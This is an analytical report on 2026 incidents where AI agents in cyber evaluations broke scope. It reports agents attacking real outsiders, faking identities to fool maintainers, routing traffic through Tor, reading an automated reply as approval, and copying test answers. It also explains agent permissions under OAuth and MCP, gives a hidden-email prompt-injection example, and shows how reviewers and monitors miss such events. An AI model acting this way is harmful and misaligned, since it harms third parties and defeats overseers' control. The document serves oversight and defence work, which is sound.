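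That last assumption was already weak when the runs began. A few days earlier, AISI had published results on cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Every model it had tested for cheating had tried it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and says the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. News of OpenAI's escape into Hugging Face was also public by then.

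Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. But he is writing with hindsight, and inventing people to deceive a stranger is very different from exploiting a flaw in an exercise. AISI says the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated, which is believable. However, it had just measured how often models leave their scope, and a model that does so with live internet access can reach systems that belong to other people.

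Providers that let a partner remove the filters could also have asked what the agents would be connected to. They had good reason to, because AISI describes both internet access and lowered safeguards as common practice in frontier evaluations. After the incident, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests to enable internet access or lower safeguards in outside tests. AISI was still better placed than anyone else to catch the problem because it knew about both settings, but it was relying on an old decision.

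### The case for a live connection

Evaluators who want internet access worry about underestimating a model. Governments and providers use test results to decide what protection a model needs before release, so an underestimate could lead to its release with too little protection. A human attacker can look up documentation, fetch tools and rent servers. AISI argues that a test without these resources may miss what a model can do, and Irregular makes a similar argument for controlled access in some of its tests.

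The argument for an open connection is strongest for reading and downloading, but an evaluator can meet much of that need without one. It can install tools in advance or keep a local copy of a software library. It can also restrict the connection, which AISI says it was already doing in all its other evaluations.

However, an allowlist of websites would not have been enough in July, because the worst of the activity took place on GitHub, which also hosts many of the tools an agent might legitimately use. The control would have had to allow downloads from GitHub while blocking new accounts, comments and uploads.

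Realism is a weaker reason to open the internet when testing other parts of an attack. Real attackers deceive employees and compromise suppliers, but a test can measure these skills against live targets only if the people and companies involved have agreed to take part. If a test needs a real cloud service, the evaluator can ask the service's owner for permission and connect the agent only to that service.

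A test can also have realistic targets without a connection to the internet. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses or prescribed attack path. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in widely used software. Testers can often install a copy of such software on a machine they own that can't reach anyone else's system.

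An open internet connection can even make the measurement worse. When agents in AISI's exercise reused accounts left by earlier agents, the later runs no longer measured what a model could do from a fresh start. Infocom, a Greek outlet, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of a sandbox based on AISI's testing framework and copied the answers to an evaluation from GitHub. Copied answers can make a score too high to reflect the model's ability, just as a missing tool can make it too low.

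### The case for disconnecting by default

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026), by a group of AI and security researchers, recommends that organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models adopt high-assurance containment immediately and "initially default to airgapping", which means disconnecting the models from the internet. It says an international body should set standards for arrangements that allow more access. Organisations should also have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

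NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories when the letter came out, and Infocom later counted 499. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. The list shows wide support for the position among academics, but it has no legal force.

Although the letter calls for airgapping, its signatories accept that some models will be online, and they want the actions open to a model to depend on how well people can predict its behaviour. In its July settings, AISI did the opposite. It gave the widest access to the newest models, whose behaviour it knew least about, and removed a safeguard at the same time.

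Applied literally, the recommendation would be hard to follow outside testing, because the models that are good at hacking are general-purpose ones that businesses use for programming and office work, which often requires an internet connection. The word "initially" leaves room for exceptions, but the signatories do not say how long the initial period should last or what evidence would justify ending it. The recommendation is much easier to defend for tests with the filters off, because few people depend on those tests and the risk of an attack is higher.

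Its diagnosis fits Irregular's tests and OpenAI's escape better than it fits AISI's tests. The signatories write of models that "bypassed insufficiently sandboxed environments", but AISI's agents had nothing to bypass because AISI had decided to allow the connection. Better sandbox technology would not have changed that decision. Disconnecting agents by default might have, because somebody would then have had to argue for an exception.

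Specialists disagree more about what the incidents mean than about how to prevent them. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports the views of two prominent AI researchers. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the letter, says that basic steps like isolating the test environment and reducing the agents' permissions could have prevented some of the breaches. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures that are not in themselves evidence of existential risk, a view that also supports fixing the engineering.

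### How much an offline test can show

AISI has since rebuilt the July problem in a full simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in September. The classifiers were off again, but the software projects, their reviewers and the internet were all simulated. GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

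Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a typical sequence. AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the model proposed an attack outside the scope. It picked a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It then used invented identities to submit harmless changes to build trust and to post comments supporting its own work, until the simulated reviewer approved the malicious change.

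The agents in July had done much the same to real people, so an offline test can reproduce this behaviour without putting anyone at risk. It also lets researchers change one thing at a time. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. A clearer prompt in July might therefore have reduced the problem, but AISI could not have relied on one to prevent it.

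Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requests for permission are of little use as a control unless someone with the authority to refuse answers them.

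The percentages are harder to apply to the real world. The simulated reviewer could be fooled, whereas the real maintainer in July refused, so the completion rate depends partly on how easy AISI made its reviewers to fool. A more skilful model will also complete more attacks even if it is no more willing to try, although AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often in general. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% cannot be compared with its 3% in July, because the July figure counts runs with any unsanctioned action and neither of Sol's actions was a completed attack.

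The ranking of the two models also depends on the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's simulation, Sol did better than Astra. Both results may be accurate for the situations they cover, since a model can respect a named target and still misuse outsiders to reach it. A provider that relied only on its own test would have missed the behaviour AISI found.

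AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was fake. This is a real weakness of offline tests, but a live connection does not remove it. In Irregular's environment, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and concluded that it was simulated. A model can mistake a real connection for a simulated one, or the reverse, but only the actual connection determines whether its actions can hurt people outside the test.

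A defender of live testing could reply that AISI knew what to simulate only because real incidents had shown it. AISI partly agrees, saying that information from earlier incidents is valuable but that a full assessment also has to find new kinds of failure. But offline tests can produce surprises too, as AISI's next range showed.

The Zero Energy range simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company and contains no planted route to the goal. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying it ran every test with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

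According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They started from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and didn't need to download anything. This weakens one of AISI's two reasons for opening the internet connection in July, at least for models as capable as these.

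Zero Energy has no cloud login services, which most organisations now use, no real employees and no security team watching for intruders. A score on the range is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could break into a typical company unnoticed. Adding the missing parts wouldn't require a connection to the whole internet. AISI could simulate some of them offline and would need the cooperation of outside companies for the rest.

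AISI also misconfigured the range's router in this test, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. They therefore began further inside the network than AISI had intended, which made the results harder to interpret. Because the range was offline, the mistake did not give the models a way to reach anyone else.

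## How tools and credentials are granted in ordinary deployments

An agent that answers a company's customer emails has to work in real accounts, so the company relies heavily on limiting what each account lets the agent do.

A small software company might connect an agent to its mail and to its code repository, which stores its programs and their past versions. It can do this through OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account. For mail, an employee logs in to the mail service directly, and the service gives the program a token, a string of characters that carries a limited permission. If the company gave the agent the employee's passwords instead, the agent could do anything the employee could do, and the mail service could not easily tell the two apart.

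Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. The protocol's current access rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), use a subset of OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP software kits a month, a fourfold increase this year. The figure shows wide use but not how many companies rely on the protocol, because automated systems download such kits repeatedly.

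### From the request to the tool call

MCP divides the work among several programs. The MCP client is part of the harness and sends the tool calls. An MCP server in front of each tool carries out the calls. An authorisation server confirms who the user is and issues tokens. A different organisation may run each of these. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment involves more parties than a user and an application. The software company deals with two MCP servers, one for mail and one for the repository, and the employee grants access to each separately.

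The repository's server rejects the client's first request because it has no token. The reply directs the client to the authorisation server and should also list the scopes the request needs. A scope is a label for one kind of permission, such as "files:read" for reading files. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens a page in the employee's browser.

On that page the employee logs in and sees a consent screen, which typically names the program and the access it requests. This may be the only decision a person makes in the process. If the employee agrees, the authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the client exchanges it for an access token. Because an attacker might intercept the code, the client must also present a secret that it created before making the request. The client must also name the server the token is for. If the authorisation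 server supports this feature, a token for the repository will not give access to the mailbox.

Access tokens normally expire. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short lifetimes to limit the damage from a leak, but it gives no specific length. Whoever runs the authorisation server sets it. That server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without the employee approving access again, so one approval can keep an agent connected for a long time.

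The employee or an administrator can end the access early by revoking the grant at the authorisation server, which then stops issuing new tokens for that grant. An existing access token may keep working until it expires, because some servers check only the token itself, not its current status at the authorisation server.

Once the client holds a token, the agent can use the repository. When the model writes a tool call, such as one proposing a change to a file, the client attaches the token and sends the request. The model does not need to see the token, and a careful developer keeps it out of the model's text.

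The MCP server must then confirm that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server. If the token's scope is too narrow, the server should refuse the request and name the missing scope. The client can then ask for a wider token, usually by sending the employee through authorisation again. An MCP server that needs data from another company's service must get a separate token for that service and must not pass along the client's.

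None of these checks covers the purpose of the action. The server checks that the token is valid and the action is permitted, but it has no information about the task the employee set.

The model provider has no separate role under the MCP rules. Its model writes the tool calls, and some providers also make the client, as Anthropic does with its Claude applications.

| Step | Who decides | Provider that only supplies the model | Provider that also makes the client |
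|---|---|---|---|
| Request for permission | Client's developer, guided by the MCP server | No part | Designs how the client asks for scopes |
| Consent screen | Employee or administrator | No part | No part in the decision |
| Token's scope and expiry | Authorisation server's operator, within what the user approved | No part | Designs how the client stores the token |
| Tool call | Model proposes it, client sends it | Can train the model to refuse and can filter its output | Can also make the client ask for confirmation |
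| Outside system's check | MCP server's operator | No part | No part |

These protections exist only where developers have built them, because MCP makes authorisation optional. Its authorisation rules also exclude servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the client. These servers take their credentials from the machine's environment, meaning its settings and files.

### A token broader than the task

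Suppose the employee asks the agent to sort bug reports, which requires permission to read and label them. The repository's server publishes a list of all its scopes, including administrative ones, but does not specify which this request needs. Under the MCP rules, the client should then ask for every scope on the list. Once the employee agrees, a mistaken command can delete the repository, and so can anyone who steals the token.

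Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose among its scopes, so the protocol's rules leave the choice to the consent process. The guidance also calls publishing every scope a common mistake and warns that people decline consent screens with excessive lists. This therefore works well only if the server's developer publishes a short list. Otherwise the employee has to notice that the list is excessive, and an employee who wants bug reports sorted has little reason to study it.

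A token that starts with narrow access can also gain more over time. Under the rules, a client requesting a wider token should include the scopes it requested before, so that earlier work does not break. An agent that sorts bug reports on Monday and edits code on Tuesday may still be able to edit code on Wednesday, when it is back to sorting reports. The procedure for adding scopes has no step that removes them when a task ends. Revoking the whole token would solve this, but it would also interrupt every other job that depends on it.

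Even a minimal set of scopes may allow more access than a task needs. Permission to read mail often covers the entire mailbox, even when the task concerns only one supplier.

### An agent steered by outside text

The company's agent is allowed to read mail, read the repository and send replies. An email arrives that looks like a customer's complaint but also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach a file of unreleased code to the reply. If the model follows the instruction, the agent opens the file and sends the email, both of which it is allowed to do. The sender, who has no access to the repository, has then used the agent's access to get the code.

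Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. OAuth cannot detect it because the token is valid and its scopes cover both actions. Narrower scopes would limit the damage, but an agent that answers technical questions may need all of these permissions.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes several vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2025 in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Text on a malicious web page could act as a command, and specially written web addresses could extract data from services the user had connected. Comet works without approval steps once the user has set it a task, so the user has little chance to stop a bad action.

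Training reduces the risk but does not remove it. Bengio and colleagues report that about half of such attacks succeed when attackers get ten attempts, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. That rate had been falling, and newer models may resist better. But a company that accepts email from the public gives attackers many more than ten attempts. It can protect itself by separating permissions so that the agent reading strangers' messages has no access to the code, or by having a person approve every attachment. Both options make the agent less useful, which is presumably why companies do not always choose them.

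The Model Context Protocol guidance uses "confused deputy" for a different attack, one that doesn't require fooling a model. Some MCP servers connect clients to another company's service and present the same identity to it for every client. Once a user has consented, the service may skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a new client and send the user a link that gives the attacker access when clicked. Developers can fix this by having the server ask for consent separately for each client. The email attack has no comparable fix, because the agent's job is to read and act on messages.

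### A credential that nobody granted

An agent's token for a company's code repository lets it propose changes to a program but not publish them. An employee asks the agent to get a corrected version to customers, and the publishing step fails. While looking for the cause, the agent finds a key to the company's cloud account, which an engineer saved in a configuration file two years ago. It uses the key to publish the corrected version directly.

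Nobody saw a consent screen for this access. The cloud service accepts the key from anyone who holds it, as with the GitHub token that GPT-5.6 Sol found in AISI's July test. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that requests with stolen tokens look legitimate to the server. It requires secure storage and recommends short lifetimes. These measures help with tokens issued under the MCP rules, but not with an old key that never expires.

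An MCP server on an employee's laptop takes its credentials from that machine and normally runs with the same privileges as the client. If the agent can also run commands there, it may be able to read the credentials for tools the employee never meant it to use.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which a vault holds the real credentials and gives other software only references to them. An agent that searches its own machine would then find a reference instead of a working key. But the company can't move a credential into the vault unless it knows the credential exists, and in the example everybody had forgotten the key. The company would have to search for old keys and revoke them, whichever model it used.

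In this example the company owns the cloud account, so it can deal with the damage internally. If the same file had contained a supplier's key, the agent could have entered a system whose owner had not agreed to give it access.

### What agent developers document

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. They collected 45 pieces of information on each agent from public documents and correspondence with the developers. They did not test how the agents behaved.

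| What the developers document | Agents |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 of 30 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| An isolated environment for the agent's actions | 9 of 30 |
| Limits on the permissions and actions of tools | 8 of 30 |
| Defences against instructions hidden in outside text | 7 of 30 |
| Stable identifying details that websites can check | 7 of 30 |
| No guardrails that the researchers could find | 9 of 30 |

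Approval rules vary with the kind of product. Three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. On six of the office platforms, a deployed agent can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and finish with no person involved. The software company HubSpot requires approval by default when a customer builds an agent with its Breeze product, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

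The figures measure documentation, which is weaker evidence than a test. A developer may isolate its agents without saying so publicly, and developers gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 entries. A documented stop button may also work badly. More than half of the entries on safety (135 of 240) contained no public information.

The sample also leaves out specialised products, such as tools that only write code, and agents that companies build for internal use. Large developers have more staff to write documentation, so smaller developers' documentation could easily be worse. The sample is getting old for a fast-changing market.

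The Index shows that the work of limiting access tends to fall to the customer. Seven of the 13 office platforms describe guardrails that a customer can set up but don't describe any isolation of their own. Staufer and colleagues call an agent built on such a platform a joint product, because neither the platform, which cannot anticipate every use, nor the customer, which cannot inspect the model, fully sees or controls what the other contributes.

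### Linking an agent's permissions to a person

According to *AI Identity*, ordinary OAuth fits agents poorly because it pushes developers either to let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent appear to be the user, or to give it a permanent key with broad access. In both cases, the outside system cannot identify who is acting and with whose permission.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to supply the missing information through a signed credential, issued by the user, that identifies the agent, the user and the permissions the user has delegated. An outside system could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person approved the kind of action the agent is attempting. Software would translate plain-language instructions into precise access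 rules that people could inspect.

This would help most with overly broad tokens. In one of the paper's examples, an agent books a flight through a service that stores the user's card and enforces a spending limit. A hidden instruction on a web page could still make the agent buy the wrong ticket, but it could not raise the limit. If the limit existed only in the prompt, the instruction might override it. In another example, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal was designed on the assumption that a physician would watch a video in the patient's file, but the agent can only read text. If the credential had described the agent, the portal could have requested human review.

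The proposal cannot show that a permitted action serves the user's purpose. The agent that attached unreleased code to an email would have presented a valid credential. The old cloud key would also keep working until the cloud service stopped accepting that kind of key.

Permissions are even harder to manage when agents delegate to other agents. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every system in the chain trace the permission back to a person. Tracing it also doesn't settle who is liable. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anybody validly granted the authority behind it. They are promoting a system of their own, but the distinction matters in practice because an employee who clicks "allow" may have no right to share the company's customer records.

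South and colleagues criticised the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in January 2025 for offering only optional access controls and no broader identity management. The protocol has since gained detailed authorisation rules, but they remain optional and do not require a token to show that an AI agent is using it.

A second proposal assigns duties to the companies involved. Researchers, AI companies and government bodies from 13 countries contributed to guidance that followed a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. It divides the work on permissions and identity among four parties:

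| Party | Duties on permissions | Duties on identity |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | None, unless it also controls the agent product | Supply verifiable facts about the model's origin and abilities, and announce major changes |
| Agent developer | Limit permissions to the current task and check tool access before each call | Build the systems that issue credentials and prove who authorised the agent |
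| Deployer | Require fresh approval for actions outside the scope | Manage credentials and repeat the checks when the agent or model changes |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments | Tie credentials to a trusted environment so that they fail elsewhere |

Limiting permissions to the current task would prevent an agent from keeping its access to edit code after the task that required it has ended. Tying credentials to one environment would make a leaked token useless elsewhere, although an agent inside that environment could still misuse it. The duty to announce model changes matters because a company may have approved its agent's access based on how an older model behaved.

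The guidance has no legal force, and one company can hold several of its roles. A provider that sells its own agent may hold three, while the software company could be both agent developer and deployer if it built the agent itself. More importantly, the list omits the system owner, who performs the last check and may be the only party able to refuse a bad request. It also doesn't require a provider that supplies only the model to ask what its customers connect the model to.

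Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, start with the system owner's power to refuse. A platform may allow a user to search, buy and send messages through an account but forbid an agent to do the same on the user's behalf. Amazon, for example, threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. Whether the user's permission binds the platform is a legal question, but Zhang and Xu ask which arrangement would work best economically.

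They argue that if platforms have full control, users and agent companies will invest too little in making agents work with a platform, because they expect that it could then block the agent or demand a share of the gains. If users have full control, agent companies will invest too little in safety, because the platform and other people bear part of the harm from overloaded systems or leaked data.

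Zhang and Xu propose a system of certified delegation, under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit permission, which the user could withdraw at any time, and would have to meet standards for security, record-keeping and data use. The platform could still block agents that did not qualify.

This would give system owners another reason to admit agents, besides trust in the company that sells them. It would not legitimise using a found key, because the protection covers only privileges the user already has. Zhang and Xu support the proposal with an economic model and simulations they call illustrative, so their results show that the reasoning is consistent but not how large the benefit would be. They also accept that platform control may be better where privacy or infrastructure security matters most.

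Certification would be hard to keep current, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model and a provider can update the model after the certifier has finished. A certified agent might also follow the hidden instruction in the email, and the certificate would make the system owner less suspicious of the agent.

### What the provider can and cannot control

A model provider can set usage rules for every customer, including those that build their own agents. It can also train the model to be cautious and can run classifiers on the model's text, but a classifier that looks for hacking would probably not flag an email with an attachment.

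A provider has more control over its own products, where it can decide which connectors (ready-made links to outside services) to offer and when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, runs on a virtual computer with limited network access and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as payments. According to Staufer and colleagues, it was the only agent in the Index that signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

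Those defaults do not apply when other companies use the model in their own products. HubSpot's Breeze agents use only OpenAI's models, but HubSpot and its customers decide which actions need approval. A company with its own client can connect it to any MCP server that accepts the connection, whether or not the model provider has approved a connector for that service.

The provider's strongest measure is to suspend the customer's account, which stops the model from proposing further actions but also stops all the customer's legitimate work with the model. Suspension does not cancel any tokens, so the software company's client would still have access to the mailbox and the repository, and the company could connect a different model to it. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among several providers' models. To withdraw the access, somebody has to revoke the grant at the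 authorisation server, where a provider that only supplies the model has no authority.

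## Who can see what the agent does, and who must tell whom

Someone has to notice what an agent is doing before anyone can revoke its credentials or warn the people it has harmed. In the 2026 tests, the model provider, the evaluator and the system owner each held part of the evidence, but some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

### What each party observes

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what evidence each party has when an agent uses a model over an API. The provider logs the text going into and out of the model, along with the time, session and customer account, but does not see the agent's tools or its actions on other systems. A victim of those actions sees them but cannot connect them to an account. Tests also involve an evaluator, which often runs both the harness and the network.

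| Party | What it can observe | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text to and from the model, with the time, session and account | Network traffic, and whether a tool result is what it appears to be |
| Tool-granting party | Commands the harness ran, their results, and traffic leaving its machines | The model's hidden reasoning, unless the provider shares it |
| System owner | Incoming requests, the accounts and addresses behind them, and changes to its own data | Which model, account or task produced the requests |

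The provider's logs are more informative than the table suggests, because the harness sends every tool result back to the model as text. If an agent opens a customer database, some of the contents will probably pass through the provider's servers. But a real login page and a simulated one can look identical in a log. The network's operator can check where an address leads, while the provider has to rely on what it believes about the test. Anthropic believed Irregular's environment was offline, so an employee reading those logs could easily have mistaken a real company for part of the scenario.

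An evaluator can sometimes see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. METR, the evaluation organisation that Anthropic engaged, lists keys that reveal a model's hidden reasoning among its sensitive credentials (METR, 2026), which implies that ordinary access to those models does not include that reasoning. Without such a key, an evaluator can see that an agent attacked a website but not whether the agent had recognised the website as real.

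When Mythos 5 published a malicious package, each party had only part of the evidence. PyPI automatically removed the package, so the registry had evidence of malware but not of who or what had written it. The security vendor whose database the model entered would have seen a login with its own valid credentials. Irregular's network had carried the upload, and Anthropic had the transcript in which the model planned it. An investigator would need Anthropic's transcript to explain the attack, Irregular's traffic logs to confirm what left the test, and the security vendor's records to establish what the model took.

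A party that detects an attack may also be unable to identify its source. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, but according to Chocron and colleagues, the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. OpenAI had separately found unusual activity in its own test, but the connection emerged only when the two investigations came together.

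### How the incidents came to light

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine | Nobody until August |
| April | Earliest incidents in Anthropic's July report | Nobody until late July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | The public, including Anthropic |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its hacking tests | Anthropic sees signs of internet access |
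| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three incidents | Anthropic |
| 25 July | Unsanctioned activity begins in AISI's test | Nobody until 28 July |
| 27 July | Anthropic sends out notices | Irregular and two of the three victims; Anthropic cannot reach the third |
| 28 July | AISI's security monitoring flags unusual traffic | AISI |
| 29 July | Irregular reports its incident to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | The public |
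| 3 August | AISI reports its incident to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts | The public |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | Anthropic |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident | The public |

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one on 21 July. Anthropic's notice then prompted Irregular to review its logs, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. Within eight days, OpenAI's disclosure had led to the discovery of a second problem involving its models.

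The victims contributed nothing to this process. The two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so a system that relies on victims' complaints would have missed both cases. The victims also could not have warned one another, because they did not know they had anything in common.

AISI told OpenAI about its incident six days after detecting it and one day before both organisations went public. Some delay is understandable, because AISI spent days going through its runs and OpenAI's model accounted for only two of the 19 unsanctioned actions. However, OpenAI could have used those days to check whether the model was behaving the same way for other evaluators. The text of the model's calls had presumably been on OpenAI's servers since the run.

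Contracts and laws can create duties to notify, but a duty is only useful if it falls on someone who has the information. An evaluator needs to tell the provider, which can look for the same behaviour elsewhere and restrict the model. The evaluator also needs to tell its other customers, because a provider usually cannot know who else has used the same test environment. Either the provider or the evaluator has to tell the system owner, and unless they agree beforehand who will, each may assume the other has.

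OpenAI and Irregular have acknowledged that these arrangements need work. OpenAI promised clearer processes for notification and escalation in outside tests. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. But a transcript that would help one company protect itself may expose another company's unreleased model, a victim's data and working credentials.

### Why reviewers miss rare events

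Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found six in which a model had broken into an outside system. Random sampling, a common way to check a collection too large for anyone to read in full, works very badly for events this rare.

Suppose that reviewers read a fraction f of the runs and always recognise a break-in. Each affected run has a 1 − f chance of being missed, so the chance of reading at least one of the six is about 1 − (1 − f)^6. Finding one run would not reveal the other incidents, though. Four of the six runs were attacks on the same company and count as one incident, while the other two incidents consisted of one run each, so the chance of finding all three incidents is about f² × (1 − (1 − f)^4).

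| Runs read | Share of all runs | Chance of finding at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 7% | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,000 | 39% | 95% | 13% |
| 137,500 | 97.5% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures make reviewers look more effective than they are, because a single run can contain nearly 1,900 actions. Irregular says the models usually left the simulation late, often hundreds of turns in, so a reviewer who read only the start of each run would have missed almost every case.

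Reviewers could improve their sample by starting with the longest runs, or with those in which the model had lost its target, since several of the break-ins followed that pattern. But the pattern became obvious only after the incidents, and a sample chosen to fit it might miss a different kind of failure.

Anthropic avoided the sampling problem by having an AI agent search the whole collection of transcripts, but the collection was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed, in which the model had also had internet access. That set included the January incident.

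Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked many similar cases, although a Claude model may share some blind spots with the Claude models it is checking.

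The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* says almost no other developer could carry out this exercise at the same scale. It also notes that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. This gives companies an incentive to search less thoroughly so that they have less to report. A duty to notify would therefore do little for cases like the January one unless companies also had a duty to look for incidents.

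### Monitoring a test that consists of hacking

Automated monitors can read every run, but they have to distinguish the hacking that the test calls for from hacking that harms outsiders. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools, like the classifiers, flag most of the legitimate attacks, which makes the rare harmful ones hard to find.

The arithmetic supports Irregular's complaint. If a monitor caught all six of the affected runs in Anthropic's July review but also flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms, which a team could investigate. If it flagged half of the harmless runs, which is plausible for a monitor that reacts to any attack, it would raise about 70,000, and the six real cases would be hard to find among them.

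However, this problem affects monitors that judge what an agent is doing. A monitor can also check where the agent's traffic is going, without deciding whether any particular attack is legitimate. AISI discovered its incident this way. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change it had proposed on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

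The same kind of check would have been easier in Irregular's tests, because the agents were supposed to be offline. Any connection to a public address would have been a warning, however ordinary the traffic looked. AISI had allowed internet access, so it had to find unusual traffic among a large amount of permitted traffic. Irregular is right that reading the logs of a hacking test is difficult, but that does not explain why nobody noticed an open connection for months.

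AISI detected the activity partly by luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the alert might not have gone off if the agent had attacked the same project over an ordinary connection. The unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days before the alert. AISI found the remaining cases by reviewing all 122 runs with a mix of automated scanning and expert reading, which would be impractical for 141,006 runs. AISI says monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing such monitoring.

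Traffic monitoring also misses violations that stay inside the test network, such as an attack on the evaluator's scoring server. To catch those, somebody has to compare the agent's actions with its scope.

Anthropic has tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it disclosed in July. New monitors, which watch a run live and can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber classifiers on its publicly released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers in its coding product's automatic mode, which look for dangerous actions generally, would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the monitors needed to find. It does not report how often the live monitors would interrupt a legitimate test, the difficulty Irregular describes.

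A fourth kind of monitor reads the model's reasoning after the run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake, and this one would have missed the package that Mythos 5 published. The model had reasoned that everything around it was fake, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was at risk.

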